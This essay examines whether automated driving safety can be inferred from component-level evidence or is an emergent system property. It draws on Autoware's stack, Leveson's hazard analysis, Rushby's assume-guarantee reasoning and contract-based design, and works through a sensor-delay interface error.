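# Safety as an emergent system property and the limits of compositional arguments for automated driving

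## Driving systems, their parts and the idea of a safety argument

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged, including steering, braking, monitoring the road and planning manoeuvres. Engineers can test each part of the system long before the car drives on a public street. They can measure how many pedestrians the detection software finds in recorded scenes, how often the brake controller fails, and how closely the wheels follow a steering command. These tests raise the question of whether a driverless car is safe if every part passes. The answer matters because evidence about parts is cheaper to gather than evidence about the finished car and is available earlier.

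SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from a standards body for vehicle engineering, provides the usual vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the ADS also handles its own failures, stopping the car if necessary, and everyone on board is a passenger. A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain, the conditions for which its designers built it, such as certain streets, weather, hours of the day and kinds of road. This domain can be very small. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and airport shuttles on enclosed courses have counted as Level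 4 for decades. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard the driving is, and a claim that a Level 4 car is safe applies only within its domain.

### One braking decision

The classical ADS is a modular stack, meaning driving software divided into separately specified stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Autoware is an open-source stack of small modules with clear inputs and outputs, and its documentation is detailed enough to trace a single decision through the whole stack. Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

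The sensing stage comes first. It merges the returns from the lidars, which measure distances with laser pulses, into one point cloud. It outputs this cloud, along with camera images and radar data if the car has them. Pedestrians and other objects have not yet been identified in this data.

The next stage is detection and classification. In Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default detector is a neural network that processes one frame at a time and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a shape and a class. It covers a square reaching 76.8 metres from the car in each direction and keeps only candidates that score at least 0.35. At 50 km/h the car covers that distance in about five and a half seconds, so the detector can give no more warning than that of a person standing straight ahead.

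A list of objects from one frame contains no history, so the tracker matches detections across frames, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. It publishes the resulting tracks ten times a second, and the car moves about 1.4 metres between messages. The prediction stage then extends each track into possible future paths, using the lanes on a stored map.

According to Autoware's *Perception*, the message that describes the pedestrian to the planner contains the probability that the object exists, a class from a list of twelve with its own probability, a position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainties, a shape, and the predicted paths with a confidence for each. Kapse criticizes detectors for typically passing on only a box and a class label. Autoware's message contains much more, but it has no field for whether the pedestrian is looking at the car. The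 planner also receives the raw lidar points that do not belong to the ground, which gives it a second path of information that bypasses the detector.

The planner uses these inputs to compute a trajectory, which Autoware's *Planning component design* defines as a path and a speed profile. Here the speed falls to zero before the crosswalk. The control stage turns the trajectory into a target acceleration, negative in this case, and a gate trims abnormal values. An adapter then looks up the brake pedal value that produces the required deceleration in this particular vehicle, and the brakes slow it. Autoware's *Control component design* assumes for this last step that the vehicle has its own anti-lock brakes and stability control.

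Each handover in this chain is an interface, which includes what one component passes to another and the timing, meaning and assumptions that go with it. A specification states what a component must do and under what conditions. One example is Autoware's interface specification for the braking and steering command, */control/command/control_cmd*. Commands go out about 33 times a second. If they come too rarely for the vehicle's current speed, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. If a value exceeds a physical limit, the vehicle reduces it to that limit. The command carries a target speed, a target acceleration and a target jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and the sender must keep the three consistent. If they conflict, which one takes priority depends on the vehicle. Autoware's control stage also compensates for the delay between a command and the car's response, but it cannot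 account for different delays for the accelerator and the brake.

An end-to-end stack replaces the separately specified stages with one jointly trained network that maps sensor data to a path or to controls. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network that turned images from a camera and a laser range finder into steering commands with a single hidden layer of twenty-nine units. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the approach's revival to problems at the interfaces of the modular stack, where a detector can score well on measures that have little to do with planning and a planner may never receive information that the sensors captured. They also note that many current end-to-end systems still contain internal stages for detection and prediction, but developers train all of them towards the final plan. Companies also combine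 the two designs. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components exchange both learned numerical codes and explicit objects, training runs through the whole model, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory the model produces.

### Why engineers divide the task

The most obvious reason to divide a driving system into modules is its complexity. A team can improve a tracker without understanding brake hydraulics. When a car brakes for an object that isn't there, an engineer can read the messages between stages to find where the false detection first appeared. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists simpler debugging and independent replacement of components as benefits of the modular pipeline.

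A car maker may buy its radar from one supplier and its brakes from another, and each supplier needs a specification to build to. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) argue that decentralised development and partial updates keep modules necessary even as AI takes over more of the stack. They want formal interface specifications that cover the data, its meaning and its timing. They report that in their own project, which involved four prototype vehicles, it was often unclear who needed which information.

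The same discipline also allows reuse. Autoware's control stage outputs an acceleration and not a brake pressure, so the same kind of command can drive both a Lexus RX 450h and a RoboRacer, a small-scale racing car. The Lexus's adapter converts the command to pedal positions, and the RoboRacer's driver software converts the speed to motor revolutions.

Rare cases bear most directly on safety. Months of road driving might never include a detection result going missing at the wrong moment, but an engineer can create that failure on a test bench by deleting the result. Autoware's documentation describes how this failure affected an earlier design, in which one component merged the results of two detectors and waited for both. If one result went missing, the component published nothing for that frame, even though the other detector had produced one. The current tracker queues whatever arrives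 and publishes on a timer, so a single lost result no longer stops the output.

### Hazards, losses and failures

In their handbook on the hazard analysis method STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as any loss of something valuable that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. This includes deaths and injuries, but can also include damage to a vehicle or the failure of a mission. A hazard is a system state that, together with unfavourable conditions in the surroundings, leads to a loss. In their example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. The plant's engineers can control the release, but not the wind or the distance to the nearest city, which may affect whether anyone dies.

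For the car at the crosswalk, the hazard is being too close to a person for its speed. In this usage, brake failure is one possible cause of the hazard rather than a hazard itself.

Safety and reliability are therefore different properties. Reliability means that a part consistently does what its specification requires, while safety means avoiding losses. Thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until signals such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicate a landing. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a runway so wet that the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up. Because the conditions for release were not met, the software kept the reversers locked, as its designers had intended, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

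The reverse case is more mundane. SAE International imagines a car on a free-flowing highway, with a Level 3 system driving, when the glass drops out of the left side mirror. A part has failed, and the failure has no effect on how the ADS drives. (It would matter more if the person in the driver's seat then had to take over and change lanes.)

### Safety cases and their evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is normally organized as a tree. The top level is a broad claim, for instance that a robotaxi service is acceptably safe in certain districts of a city. Narrower claims, perhaps one for each hazard, support the broad claim, and test results and analyses support the narrower ones. The argument also rests on assumptions, and some developers attach measurable indicators to the claims so that they can check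 during operation whether those assumptions still hold.

Schubert and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian on a crosswalk, where the hazard is a possible collision after a missed detection. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability of a miss while the car is driving, but nobody can measure it directly because the car has no independent record of the people it failed to detect. The specialists responsible for the detector can offer substitutes, such as estimates of the perception model's uncertainty, or the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed, all of which affect how well perception works.

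Some of the evidence in a safety case concerns single components. A detector's recall, for example, is the share of pedestrians in a test set that it finds, and a brake controller's failure rate is its number of failures per hour of operation. Engineers can measure such figures precisely and repeatably, even for conditions that a car would seldom meet on the road. But the figures are averages over a particular test. A recall of 99 per cent can mean that the detector occasionally misses many different people for a single frame, which a tracker can bridge, or that it misses one person in every frame.

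Other evidence concerns the whole system. In a closed-loop test, the complete stack drives in simulation or on a track, and its actions change what its sensors pick up next. An open-loop test only compares the planned path with what a driver did in a recording. Guan and colleagues consider such comparisons weak evidence of safe driving because they often fail to capture collision avoidance or recovery from the system's own mistakes. The most direct evidence is driving on public roads. In 2025, Waymo reported well over 100 million fully autonomous miles and, by its own comparison, less than a tenth of the serious-injury crashes of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) put the total at 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. This record covers only the places and conditions in which the cars drove, and it spans many versions of the software, which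 Waymo keeps revising.

### The two positions

According to the compositional position, a safety case can rest mainly on the system's components. In this view, the system is safe if each component meets its specification and the specifications together cover the driving task within the operational design domain. Traditional hazard analysis is similar in that analysts estimate the probability that each component fails and combine the results into an estimate for the whole system. If an accident happens even though every component met its specification, a defender of this position can answer that one of the specifications was wrong or incomplete, and that the remedy is to correct it and test again.

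The systems position, which the engineer Nancy Leveson has done most to develop, treats safety as an emergent property, one that depends on how the parts interact. Its defenders accept that parts break and that testing them is worthwhile, but hold that accidents can also arise from interactions among components that all satisfy their requirements, and that examining the components one at a time will not find these interactions. They therefore argue that the analysis has to start from the hazards of the whole system and work down to the parts, and include the software and the people who operate the system from the beginning.

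## What it means to call safety an emergent property

Philosophers have used "emergent" for properties that physics could never explain, and engineers use it for unforeseen faults. Leveson's claim that safety is emergent does not have to mean either. Her argument is short, and some of its steps are much stronger than others.

### Leveson's argument

Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, uses the example of a valve in an industrial plant. An engineer can put the valve on a bench and measure its reliability as a probability, for a given time and under given conditions. No bench test will tell the engineer whether the plant is safe. Leveson goes further and calls statements about the "safety of the valve" meaningless without information about where the valve is used. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

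1. Whether a component helps to cause a loss depends on the context in which it works.
2. That context includes the other components and the surroundings of the system.
3. So no component is safe or unsafe by itself.
4. So engineers have to impose safety as constraints on the whole, covering both the behaviour of the parts and their interactions.

Leveson uses the example of a gun to argue that safety depends on context. A gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but in a crowded mall it is just as reliable but not safe. In driving, Autoware's default detector has a range of 76.8 metres. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 93 metres from 130 km/h, not counting reaction time. The same detector, with the same test scores, therefore has more than enough range for a city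 street but too little for a motorway.

A defender of the compositional position can fairly reply that reliability depends on context too. It is defined under "given conditions", and Leveson admits in a footnote that heat or magnetic interference can change it. If engineers can attach conditions to a reliability figure, they can attach them to a safety claim and call the detector safe up to a certain speed on dry roads. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves that each component behaves as specified provided that its surroundings do too, works roughly this way. The practical difference is how much the engineers have to write down. A range of temperatures and pressures may be enough for the valve's reliability. For the detector's safety, the conditions include the car's speed, brakes and tyres and how its planner responds to uncertain detections, which is a large part of the rest of the system.

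A component's context includes the other components, though engineers often assume that a fixed interface makes them irrelevant. Leveson and Thomas give a counterexample from a paper by Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The controller for an aircraft's wing flaps sends other functions a yes-or-no signal, "flaps extended". The signal could mean that the flaps have left the "up" position, that they have reached the first extended position, or merely that the pilot has moved the lever. The flaps leave "up" almost at once but may take five to ten seconds to reach the next position, and after a hydraulic failure the lever can move without the flaps moving. If the flap team changes how the controller computes the signal, the interface document stays the same and the controller still works as its designers intend, but every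 function that receives the signal is now responding to a different condition.

The surroundings can matter just as much. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. On a car ferry, every parked car moves with its engine off. Every device worked as designed and disabled its car during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

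### Hazards that belong to one part

The conclusion that no component is safe or unsafe by itself follows if "by itself" means "whatever the context". But "meaningless" is too strong, because engineers can learn a good deal about danger from a single part. Leveson and Thomas recommend intrinsically safe design, in which a system cannot produce the hazard, for example because it holds too little energy to explode. An engineer can establish that without knowing much about the building around it.

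Stoop (2016) argues in *Safety* that safety is primarily an inherent property, which designers put into a system from the conceptual phase onwards. His main example is the aerodynamic stall, a hazard inherent in every fixed-wing aircraft. When a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the flow separates from it and the wing loses lift. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died this way in 1896. The Wright brothers encountered the problem in 1901 and chose a layout that made recovery gentler, but stalls still play a part in airliner crashes such as that of Air France flight 447.

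Stoop is right that an engineer could find this hazard by studying one component. But a wing stalls only in moving air, so even a wind tunnel test supplies some context, and whether a stall kills anyone depends on the aircraft's height, controls and crew. Stoop's own analysis also extends beyond the wing. He notes that a stall depends only on the angle of the wing to the air, yet commercial aircraft have no direct indicator of that angle and derive it from airspeed. He also says that intrinsic hazards show up as emergent properties in operation if designers have not dealt with them. He and Leveson therefore disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about where to start the analysis. Cars have intrinsic hazards too. At 50 km/h, a two-tonne car carries about 190 kilojoules of kinetic energy whatever software drives it, and an analyst who considered only interactions could overlook that energy.

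Another of Stoop's cases, however, supports Leveson. The Dutch and Belgian governments commissioned a high-speed railway between Amsterdam and Brussels, and auditors later counted sixteen parties to the project, each working to its own contract. The new trains passed all the European certification procedures and then ran for about forty days. During a few days of snow in that period, they lost a metal plate and a battery pack caught fire, and the authorities withdrew their licence. Stoop concludes that the system was safe but neither available nor reliable, though the fire seems to count against calling it safe. He explains that each party optimized its own part and nobody oversaw how the parts fitted together.

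### From constraints on the whole to goals for the parts

The last step of Leveson's argument is right that safety requirements come from the system as a whole. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its car deck doors open. The constraint that the doors be closed before departure concerns the ship, the harbour and the timetable together, and nobody could derive it by testing the doors. Once someone has stated the constraint, however, it can be divided into individual jobs. The assistant boatswain was supposed to close the doors, and the first officer was supposed to stay on deck until they were shut. That day the first officer returned to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice, and the captain believed the doors were closed.

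Leveson's argument therefore shows that the analysis has to begin with the whole system. It leaves open whether engineers can then divide a constraint on the system into a complete set of requirements for its parts.

Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, put this question into mathematical form. They had earlier developed a method called Indirect Control Path Analysis, which traces the components that influence a safety goal, including those that do so only through other components, and derives a subgoal for each. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides by a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, restates the central idea. Let G be a safety goal for the whole car, such as never colliding with anything, and let G₁ to Gₙ be goals for its components. The goal G is composable if

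G ⇔ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ

where ∧ means "and" and ⇔ means "exactly when". The car then avoids collisions exactly when every component meets its own goal. The goal is emergent if the equivalence holds only with some further, unknown condition X:

G ⇔ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ X

An emergent goal can still be partially composable if engineers find subgoals that secure part of G, so that less depends on X. Designers then try to make X as small as possible. According to Rushby, X appears because "collision" has no meaning for a brake, which responds only to commands for more or less force, so someone has to translate the goal into the brake's terms, and the translation may lose something.

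In the example of the pedestrian at the crosswalk, G₁ might require the detector to report everyone within its range, G₂ might require the planner to stop short of everyone reported, and G₃ might require the brakes to deliver the deceleration the planner commands. All three can hold on an icy road while the car slides into the pedestrian. An engineer who notices this can add a condition about grip and have a component estimate it. Grip then stops being part of X, but X still contains whatever nobody has noticed.

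Black and Koopman tried the approach on a semi-autonomous automotive system. They derived goals for its key subsystems, then monitored both the system goals and the subsystem goals in an implementation of the vehicle. If a system goal and a subgoal fail together, the subsystem monitor has caught the problem and the engineer knows which part to inspect. If the system goal fails while every subgoal holds, the formula implies that X was false.

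The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system's safety goals and missed others, so the subgoals Black and Koopman had derived from those goals did not fully cover them. Monitoring at both levels also revealed some safety-related errors that testers might not have been able to perceive.

The result covers one vehicle and one way of dividing its goals. It shows that a systematic method can leave gaps even when its inventors apply it. A miss proves that the list of subgoals was incomplete, but a longer list might have caught the same violation, so the result does not show that safety cannot be decomposed in principle. The successes show that checking the parts is worthwhile even for a goal that counts as emergent.

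Rushby thinks the formula rests on an impoverished view of how local goals combine when components interact. His complaint seems fair, because joining the goals with "and" treats each one as something a component achieves alone. A planner, for example, can stop short of a pedestrian only if the tracker's messages reach it in time. A better account would include what each component needs from the others, but it would still need some equivalent of X for the needs nobody had listed.

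### Four meanings of "emergent"

Black and Koopman's X stands for something unknown, which is a different idea from Leveson's argument about context. People use "emergent" in at least four senses, and much of the disagreement about whether safety is emergent comes from switching between them.

An emergent property need not be unexpected, although engineers often use the word that way. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required, and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about this function. Telling them about it would have removed the surprise, but the aircraft would have been just as dangerous if the software had stayed the same.

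A property can also be emergent in the sense that no specification mentions it. This is the core of what Rushby calls emergent misbehavior. Engineers verify every component, assemble them, and verify that the whole has properties P, Q and R, yet the system fails in operation, possibly because it also needed a property S that nobody wrote down. Rushby remarks that the engineers would have found the failure if they had tried to verify S. They may have missed S because, like "collision", it is described in terms that apply to the whole system and have no counterpart in the terms used for the parts.

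Rushby also describes failures in which engineers have identified the right requirement but their proof that the system meets it is flawed. Suppose they have shown that components A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When all three run together, some behaviour of C disturbs the exchange between A and B, and P no longer holds, even though A and B are behaving correctly and C is doing everything Q requires. In a car, A might be the planner, B the brake controller and C a program that updates the map on the same processor as the planner. If C uses too much processor time, the braking command goes out late. Checking the components in pairs would not reveal this problem, which Rushby gives as the reason the FAA certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

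Leveson's argument works only if "emergent" means dependent on interaction between parts. *Distributed Real Time Cyber Physical Systems* (2018), a set of course slides from the University of Florence, defines a behavior of the whole as emergent exactly when it goes beyond what the parts show non-relationally, meaning without reference to any other part. The detector's recall on recorded images is non-relational. Ryan (2007), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, takes a similar view but defines emergence by scope, meaning how much of the world a description covers, instead of by higher and lower levels. More detail about the detector will never reveal whether the car stops in time, but a wider description that includes the brakes and the road might.

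Finally, emergence can mean irreducibility in principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British emergentists sought a middle way between mechanism and vitalism about living things. Mechanists held that an organism's properties are resultant, meaning that the properties and relations of its parts fully explain them. Vitalists held that life needs some extra ingredient. The emergentists rejected the extra ingredient but still held that the whole was more than the sum and arrangement of its parts.

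Rushby distinguishes weak and strong emergence in the later literature. With weak emergence, one can compute the behaviour of the whole from the parts, but only by simulating it, because no accurate description is simpler than the system itself. With strong emergence, it is not obvious that one can compute the behaviour at all, and the whole also acts back on the parts, as when a flock flows around an obstacle and each bird responds to its neighbours. The engineering literature uses the same terms differently. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, reports a scheme of simple, weak and strong emergence in which "strong" refers to behaviour that nobody expected.

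### Which meaning the safety claim needs

Leveson calls emergent properties "irreducible". *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), a post on a blog about the philosophy of social science, argues that she means something milder than strong emergence, because she also expects lower levels to explain higher ones. Her own example supports this reading. She writes that the shape of an apple has no meaning in a description of single cells but is "eventually explainable" in terms of them. In the old dispute about organisms, this would put her with the mechanists, who from the start allowed their explanations to include relations among the parts.

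The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows that an interaction accident can surprise a system's builders and still be simple to explain. When the spacecraft's landing legs deployed during descent, the movement produced false signals in the touchdown sensors. Leveson and Thomas say that this noise was expected but was missing from the software's requirements. The software engineers had also started the program early to spread the load on the processor, so it was running when the noise came. The program registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The loss depended on the interaction between the legs, sensors and software, and also involved a missing requirement. An engineer who had read the notes on the legs alongside the software requirements could have predicted it without a simulation.

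Strong emergence would undermine Leveson's method, STPA, in which analysts look for hazards by examining how a system's parts control one another. They couldn't find hazards this way if no knowledge of the parts and their relations could explain why the system is unsafe. Weak emergence is less damaging, and it may well describe some driving behaviour, such as how a large neural network responds to a street absent from its training data. The safety claim doesn't depend on weak emergence, though, because safety can't be inferred from the parts taken singly if it depends on how they interact.

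Rushby suspects that even weak emergence only reflects the weakness of current theories, and that a quality stops being emergent once someone explains how it arises. This seems about right for the causes of accidents. He traces emergent misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements, the components' behaviour or their interactions, and engineers can reduce this ignorance with work.

### Is the claim trivial?

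The claim that safety is emergent may seem trivial if "emergent" means only that safety depends on interaction. A car's weight also belongs to the whole car, and adding up the parts gives it without any systems theory. Leveson and Thomas use weight to show when decomposition works. It works if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and if analysts can examine the interactions in pairs and combine the results. Weight easily meets these conditions, but the stop at the crosswalk does not, because braking dips the car's nose and tilts the cameras, so the planner's decision changes the images the detector uses next.

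*Emergent Properties*, a sceptical note on the concept, distinguishes two senses of emergence. In the weaker sense, a system's property is emergent if the non-relational properties of its parts don't account for it. Even pressure and volume are emergent in this sense, so the note dismisses it as uninteresting. In the stronger sense, the property must remain unaccounted for even when relations among the parts are included, and finding a single real case would be a remarkable discovery. Safety as Leveson describes it is emergent only in the weaker sense, which makes her claim close to trivial as metaphysics.

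The claim that safety is emergent is more useful as a point about evidence. Some properties of a whole follow from the parts by a rule that engineers know in advance. Weights add, and reliabilities multiply if failures are independent, so a chain of three parts that each work 99 per cent of the time works about 97 per cent of the time. No such general rule turns a detector's recall and a brake's failure rate into the probability of hitting a pedestrian, because that probability also depends on how the parts are connected and where the car drives. Any argument from parts to safety therefore needs a further premise about their arrangement, which engineers have to establish for each design. A safety case that lists only component results omits this premise. Leveson's argument does not show that engineers can never supply it.

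### Does it excuse engineers from analysis?

A developer could also misuse the word "emergent" to argue that, because safety emerges only when the whole system runs, they can skip the analysis, put the cars on the road and count the crashes. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a different conclusion after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his Normal Accident Theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both highly interactively complex, meaning prone to unplanned interactions, and very tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one part quickly reaches others. He thought that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

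Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's diagnosis but not his pessimism. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, though they agree that it can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify the design or separate parts that do not need to affect each other. Air traffic control uses separation by dividing the airspace into sectors, restricting what passes between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

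Dulac and colleagues concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system. But they argue that thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident, and that some protections, such as lifeboats, work without anyone predicting the cause. This is a fairly good answer. If "emergent" means "dependent on interaction" rather than "unexpected", engineers have interactions to examine and less excuse for waiting to see what happens. However, they cannot be certain they have listed every interaction, and a public road has many more than an airspace that controllers have deliberately kept simple.

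Rushby proposes shortening the list by building systems so that local properties "may safely compose (well, reasonably safely)". Rushby's *Composing Safe Systems* attributes failures in systems built from components generally to unintended or incorrect interactions, and partitioning helps to eliminate the unintended ones. Partitioning separates the resources that components use, so that one program cannot write into another's memory or take over its processor. The map updater could then no longer delay the braking command. However, partitioning the computers does not prevent physical interactions between other parts of the machine. Rushby's example is Concorde, whose tyres and fuel tanks had no data connection. In 2000, debris from a burst tyre struck the wing and a tank ruptured.

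## When safety can be inferred from the parts

Engineers need a rule for composing local properties safely, and computer scientists have one. Under this rule, each component's specification also states what the component needs from its surroundings, and engineers must prove that the other components and the road meet those needs. This makes the compositional argument much stronger than a list of test results.

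A safety case needs to show only that the car is safe if every subgoal holds. Black and Koopman's formula also requires the converse, that every subgoal holds if the car is safe. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) use statistics on a car's components to argue for or against its safety, and stress the difference between sufficient and necessary conditions. If a detector falls short of a performance target that was sufficient for safety, the argument has a gap, but the car may still be safe.

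### The assume-guarantee rule

The notation ⟨q⟩ A ⟨p⟩ means that component A maintains property p as long as its surroundings maintain property q. The simplest assume-guarantee rule has two premises and a conclusion:

⟨true⟩ B ⟨q⟩

⟨q⟩ A ⟨p⟩

therefore ⟨true⟩ A ∥ B ⟨p⟩

Let B be the perception software and A the planner and brakes. Let q be "every gap the planner uses is within 2 metres of the true gap" and p be "the car stops short of whatever is ahead". The top line then means that perception keeps its error within 2 metres in any surroundings, because the condition "true" always holds. The middle line means that the planner and brakes stop the car in time if the gaps are that accurate. The symbol ∥ means that the components run together, so the conclusion is that the combined system stops the car in time in any surroundings. Engineers can draw this conclusion without testing the combination,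 provided both premises are true and q means the same thing in both.

The top line is unrealistic, because perception also needs something from the rest of the car. It may be accurate only below a certain speed, which the planner controls. Rushby gives the version in which each component relies on the other:

⟨p⟩ B ⟨q⟩

⟨q⟩ A ⟨p⟩

therefore ⟨true⟩ A ∥ B ⟨p ∧ q⟩

In ordinary logic, it is a fallacy to conclude that two components both work correctly because each does so when the other does. Suppose the planner keeps the car below 60 km/h as long as the reported gaps are accurate, and the reported gaps are accurate as long as the car stays below 60 km/h. A car doing 100 km/h with wildly wrong gaps violates neither statement, because each applies only when the other component works correctly.

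The usual repair is to reason step by step through time. Engineers show that p and q both hold when the system starts. They then show that if q has held up to one step, A maintains p at the next, and that if p has held up to one step, B maintains q at the next. By induction, both properties hold at every step. The time lag is essential, since the argument fails if each component relies on what the other does at the same instant. The repair works for properties of the form "this never happens" but not for "this eventually happens", because two programs that each wait for the other's first message can wait forever.

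If either component breaks its guarantee even once, the induction proves nothing about what happens afterwards. This limitation may be tolerable for a brake controller that breaks its guarantee once in a billion hours, but it is serious for a detector that does so every day.

Rushby notes that if different teams build components A and B without knowledge of each other's work, they need foresight or luck to choose assumptions and guarantees that match. He describes two ways to reduce this need. Engineers can verify A in an idealized environment and later show that B behaves like that environment, or they can design A first and calculate the weakest assumptions under which it works.

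Rushby demonstrates the calculation on a self-checking pair, in which two identical controllers receive the same input and a checker passes on their output only if they agree. Using a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviours for violations, he found four ways for a wrong output to get through. For example, both controllers can fail and produce the same wrong answer. More worryingly, the part that distributes the input can send the same wrong value to both, and they will then agree. That part can be as simple as a solder joint. If the joint adds resistance, one controller may read a weak voltage as 1 and the other as 0, and their outputs may still coincide. Rushby had the checker compare the inputs too, which removed this last problem when neither controller is faulty. He then stated explicit assumptions that rule out the remaining problems and proved the pair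 correct under those assumptions.

Rushby calls finding assumptions and finding hazards duals, since a condition that the design needs is the negation of a condition that can defeat it. This brings the two positions closer, because a compositional proof done properly includes a search for hazards, though only those the model can represent.

### Contracts and parts built for an unknown car

Contract-based design uses the rule to organize development. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A now stands for the assumptions and G for the guarantee. To combine components, engineers check that each one's assumptions follow from the others' guarantees and stated facts about the road, and that the guarantees together imply the system's goal. A new component can replace an old one if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantee is no weaker.

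In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) apply contracts to the parts of a simplified emergency braking system, which must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead in a required share of cases. The perception contract bounds the error in the measured distance. The control contract requires full braking when the distance is below a danger threshold that depends on speed, and the actuator contract requires that full braking reduce the speed by a given amount. A designer may be able to prove the control contract and measure the braking separately, so most of the difficulty lies in perception.

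The example has three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within the permitted error, only the camera's reading can be outside it, so the median must be within it too. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove the perception contract for wide vehicles in clear air and use all their simulations to test the other conditions. This gave them a stronger probabilistic guarantee than testing the complete system with the same amount of computation.

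The result shows that decomposition can produce better evidence with less effort. The result still depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true and on the simulated traffic resembling real traffic, and the system is far simpler than a robotaxi.

Some contracts come from the top down. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo typically derives sensor requirements by breaking down the manoeuvres the car has to perform. For instance, driving at highway speed requires a longer forward sensing range than driving on residential roads with a 25 mph limit. A requirement derived this way already includes the context that Leveson finds missing from component tests.

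Suppliers often develop a radar or a microcontroller before they know which car will use it. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, calls such a product a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes safety requirements and facts about the future vehicle, develops the part around these assumptions, and hands them over with the part. The car maker must then check each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one is wrong, somebody has to change the vehicle or the part, or show that the difference is harmless.

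A modular safety case divides the safety argument into modules. The braking team, for example, writes a safety case for the brakes, with its claims, evidence and assumptions, and other teams can rely on the claims without rereading the evidence. The integrator then shows that the assumptions hold in this car. When the braking team changes its software, reviewers need to recheck only that module and its links to other modules, unless the change affects a claim or assumption.

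These methods can check only what somebody has written down. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system. They point out that ISO 26262 starts from a safe functional specification. If the specification never requires the car to slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction, so no safety requirement about potholes will follow and no supplier will receive an assumption to check.

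### A five-metre error between two correct parts

Suppose perception's estimate of the gap to an obstacle is accurate to within 1 metre when it is made, and reaches the planner 0.2 seconds later. The planner stops the car in time if the estimate is off by at most 2 metres when the planner uses it. Both teams test their components thoroughly, and both components pass.

The car now approaches a stationary truck at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The true gap is 40 metres and perception measures it as 41, which is within its specification. By the time the planner uses the figure, the car has travelled another 4 metres and the true gap is 36. The planner's figure is wrong by 5 metres, in the dangerous direction. In general, with measurement error e, closing speed v and delay τ,

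error at use ≤ e + vτ = 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5 metres.

This is an interface hazard, and testing the components separately won't reveal it. A contract check will reveal it by checking whether an error of at most 1 metre at measurement, a delay of at most 0.2 seconds and a closing speed of at most 20 metres per second together imply an error of at most 2 metres at use. They don't, and the truck is a counterexample.

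The engineers can also use the formula to decide what to change. The two components are compatible at closing speeds up to 5 metres per second, or at 20 metres per second if the delay falls to 0.05 seconds. Alternatively, perception can timestamp each gap measurement, and the planner can subtract the distance covered since then. An error of up to 2 metres per second in the estimated closing speed would then leave a gap error of up to 0.4 metres. A moving car that starts braking at 7 metres per second squared would add another 0.14 metres. With the original metre, the total is 1.54 metres, within the planner's limit.

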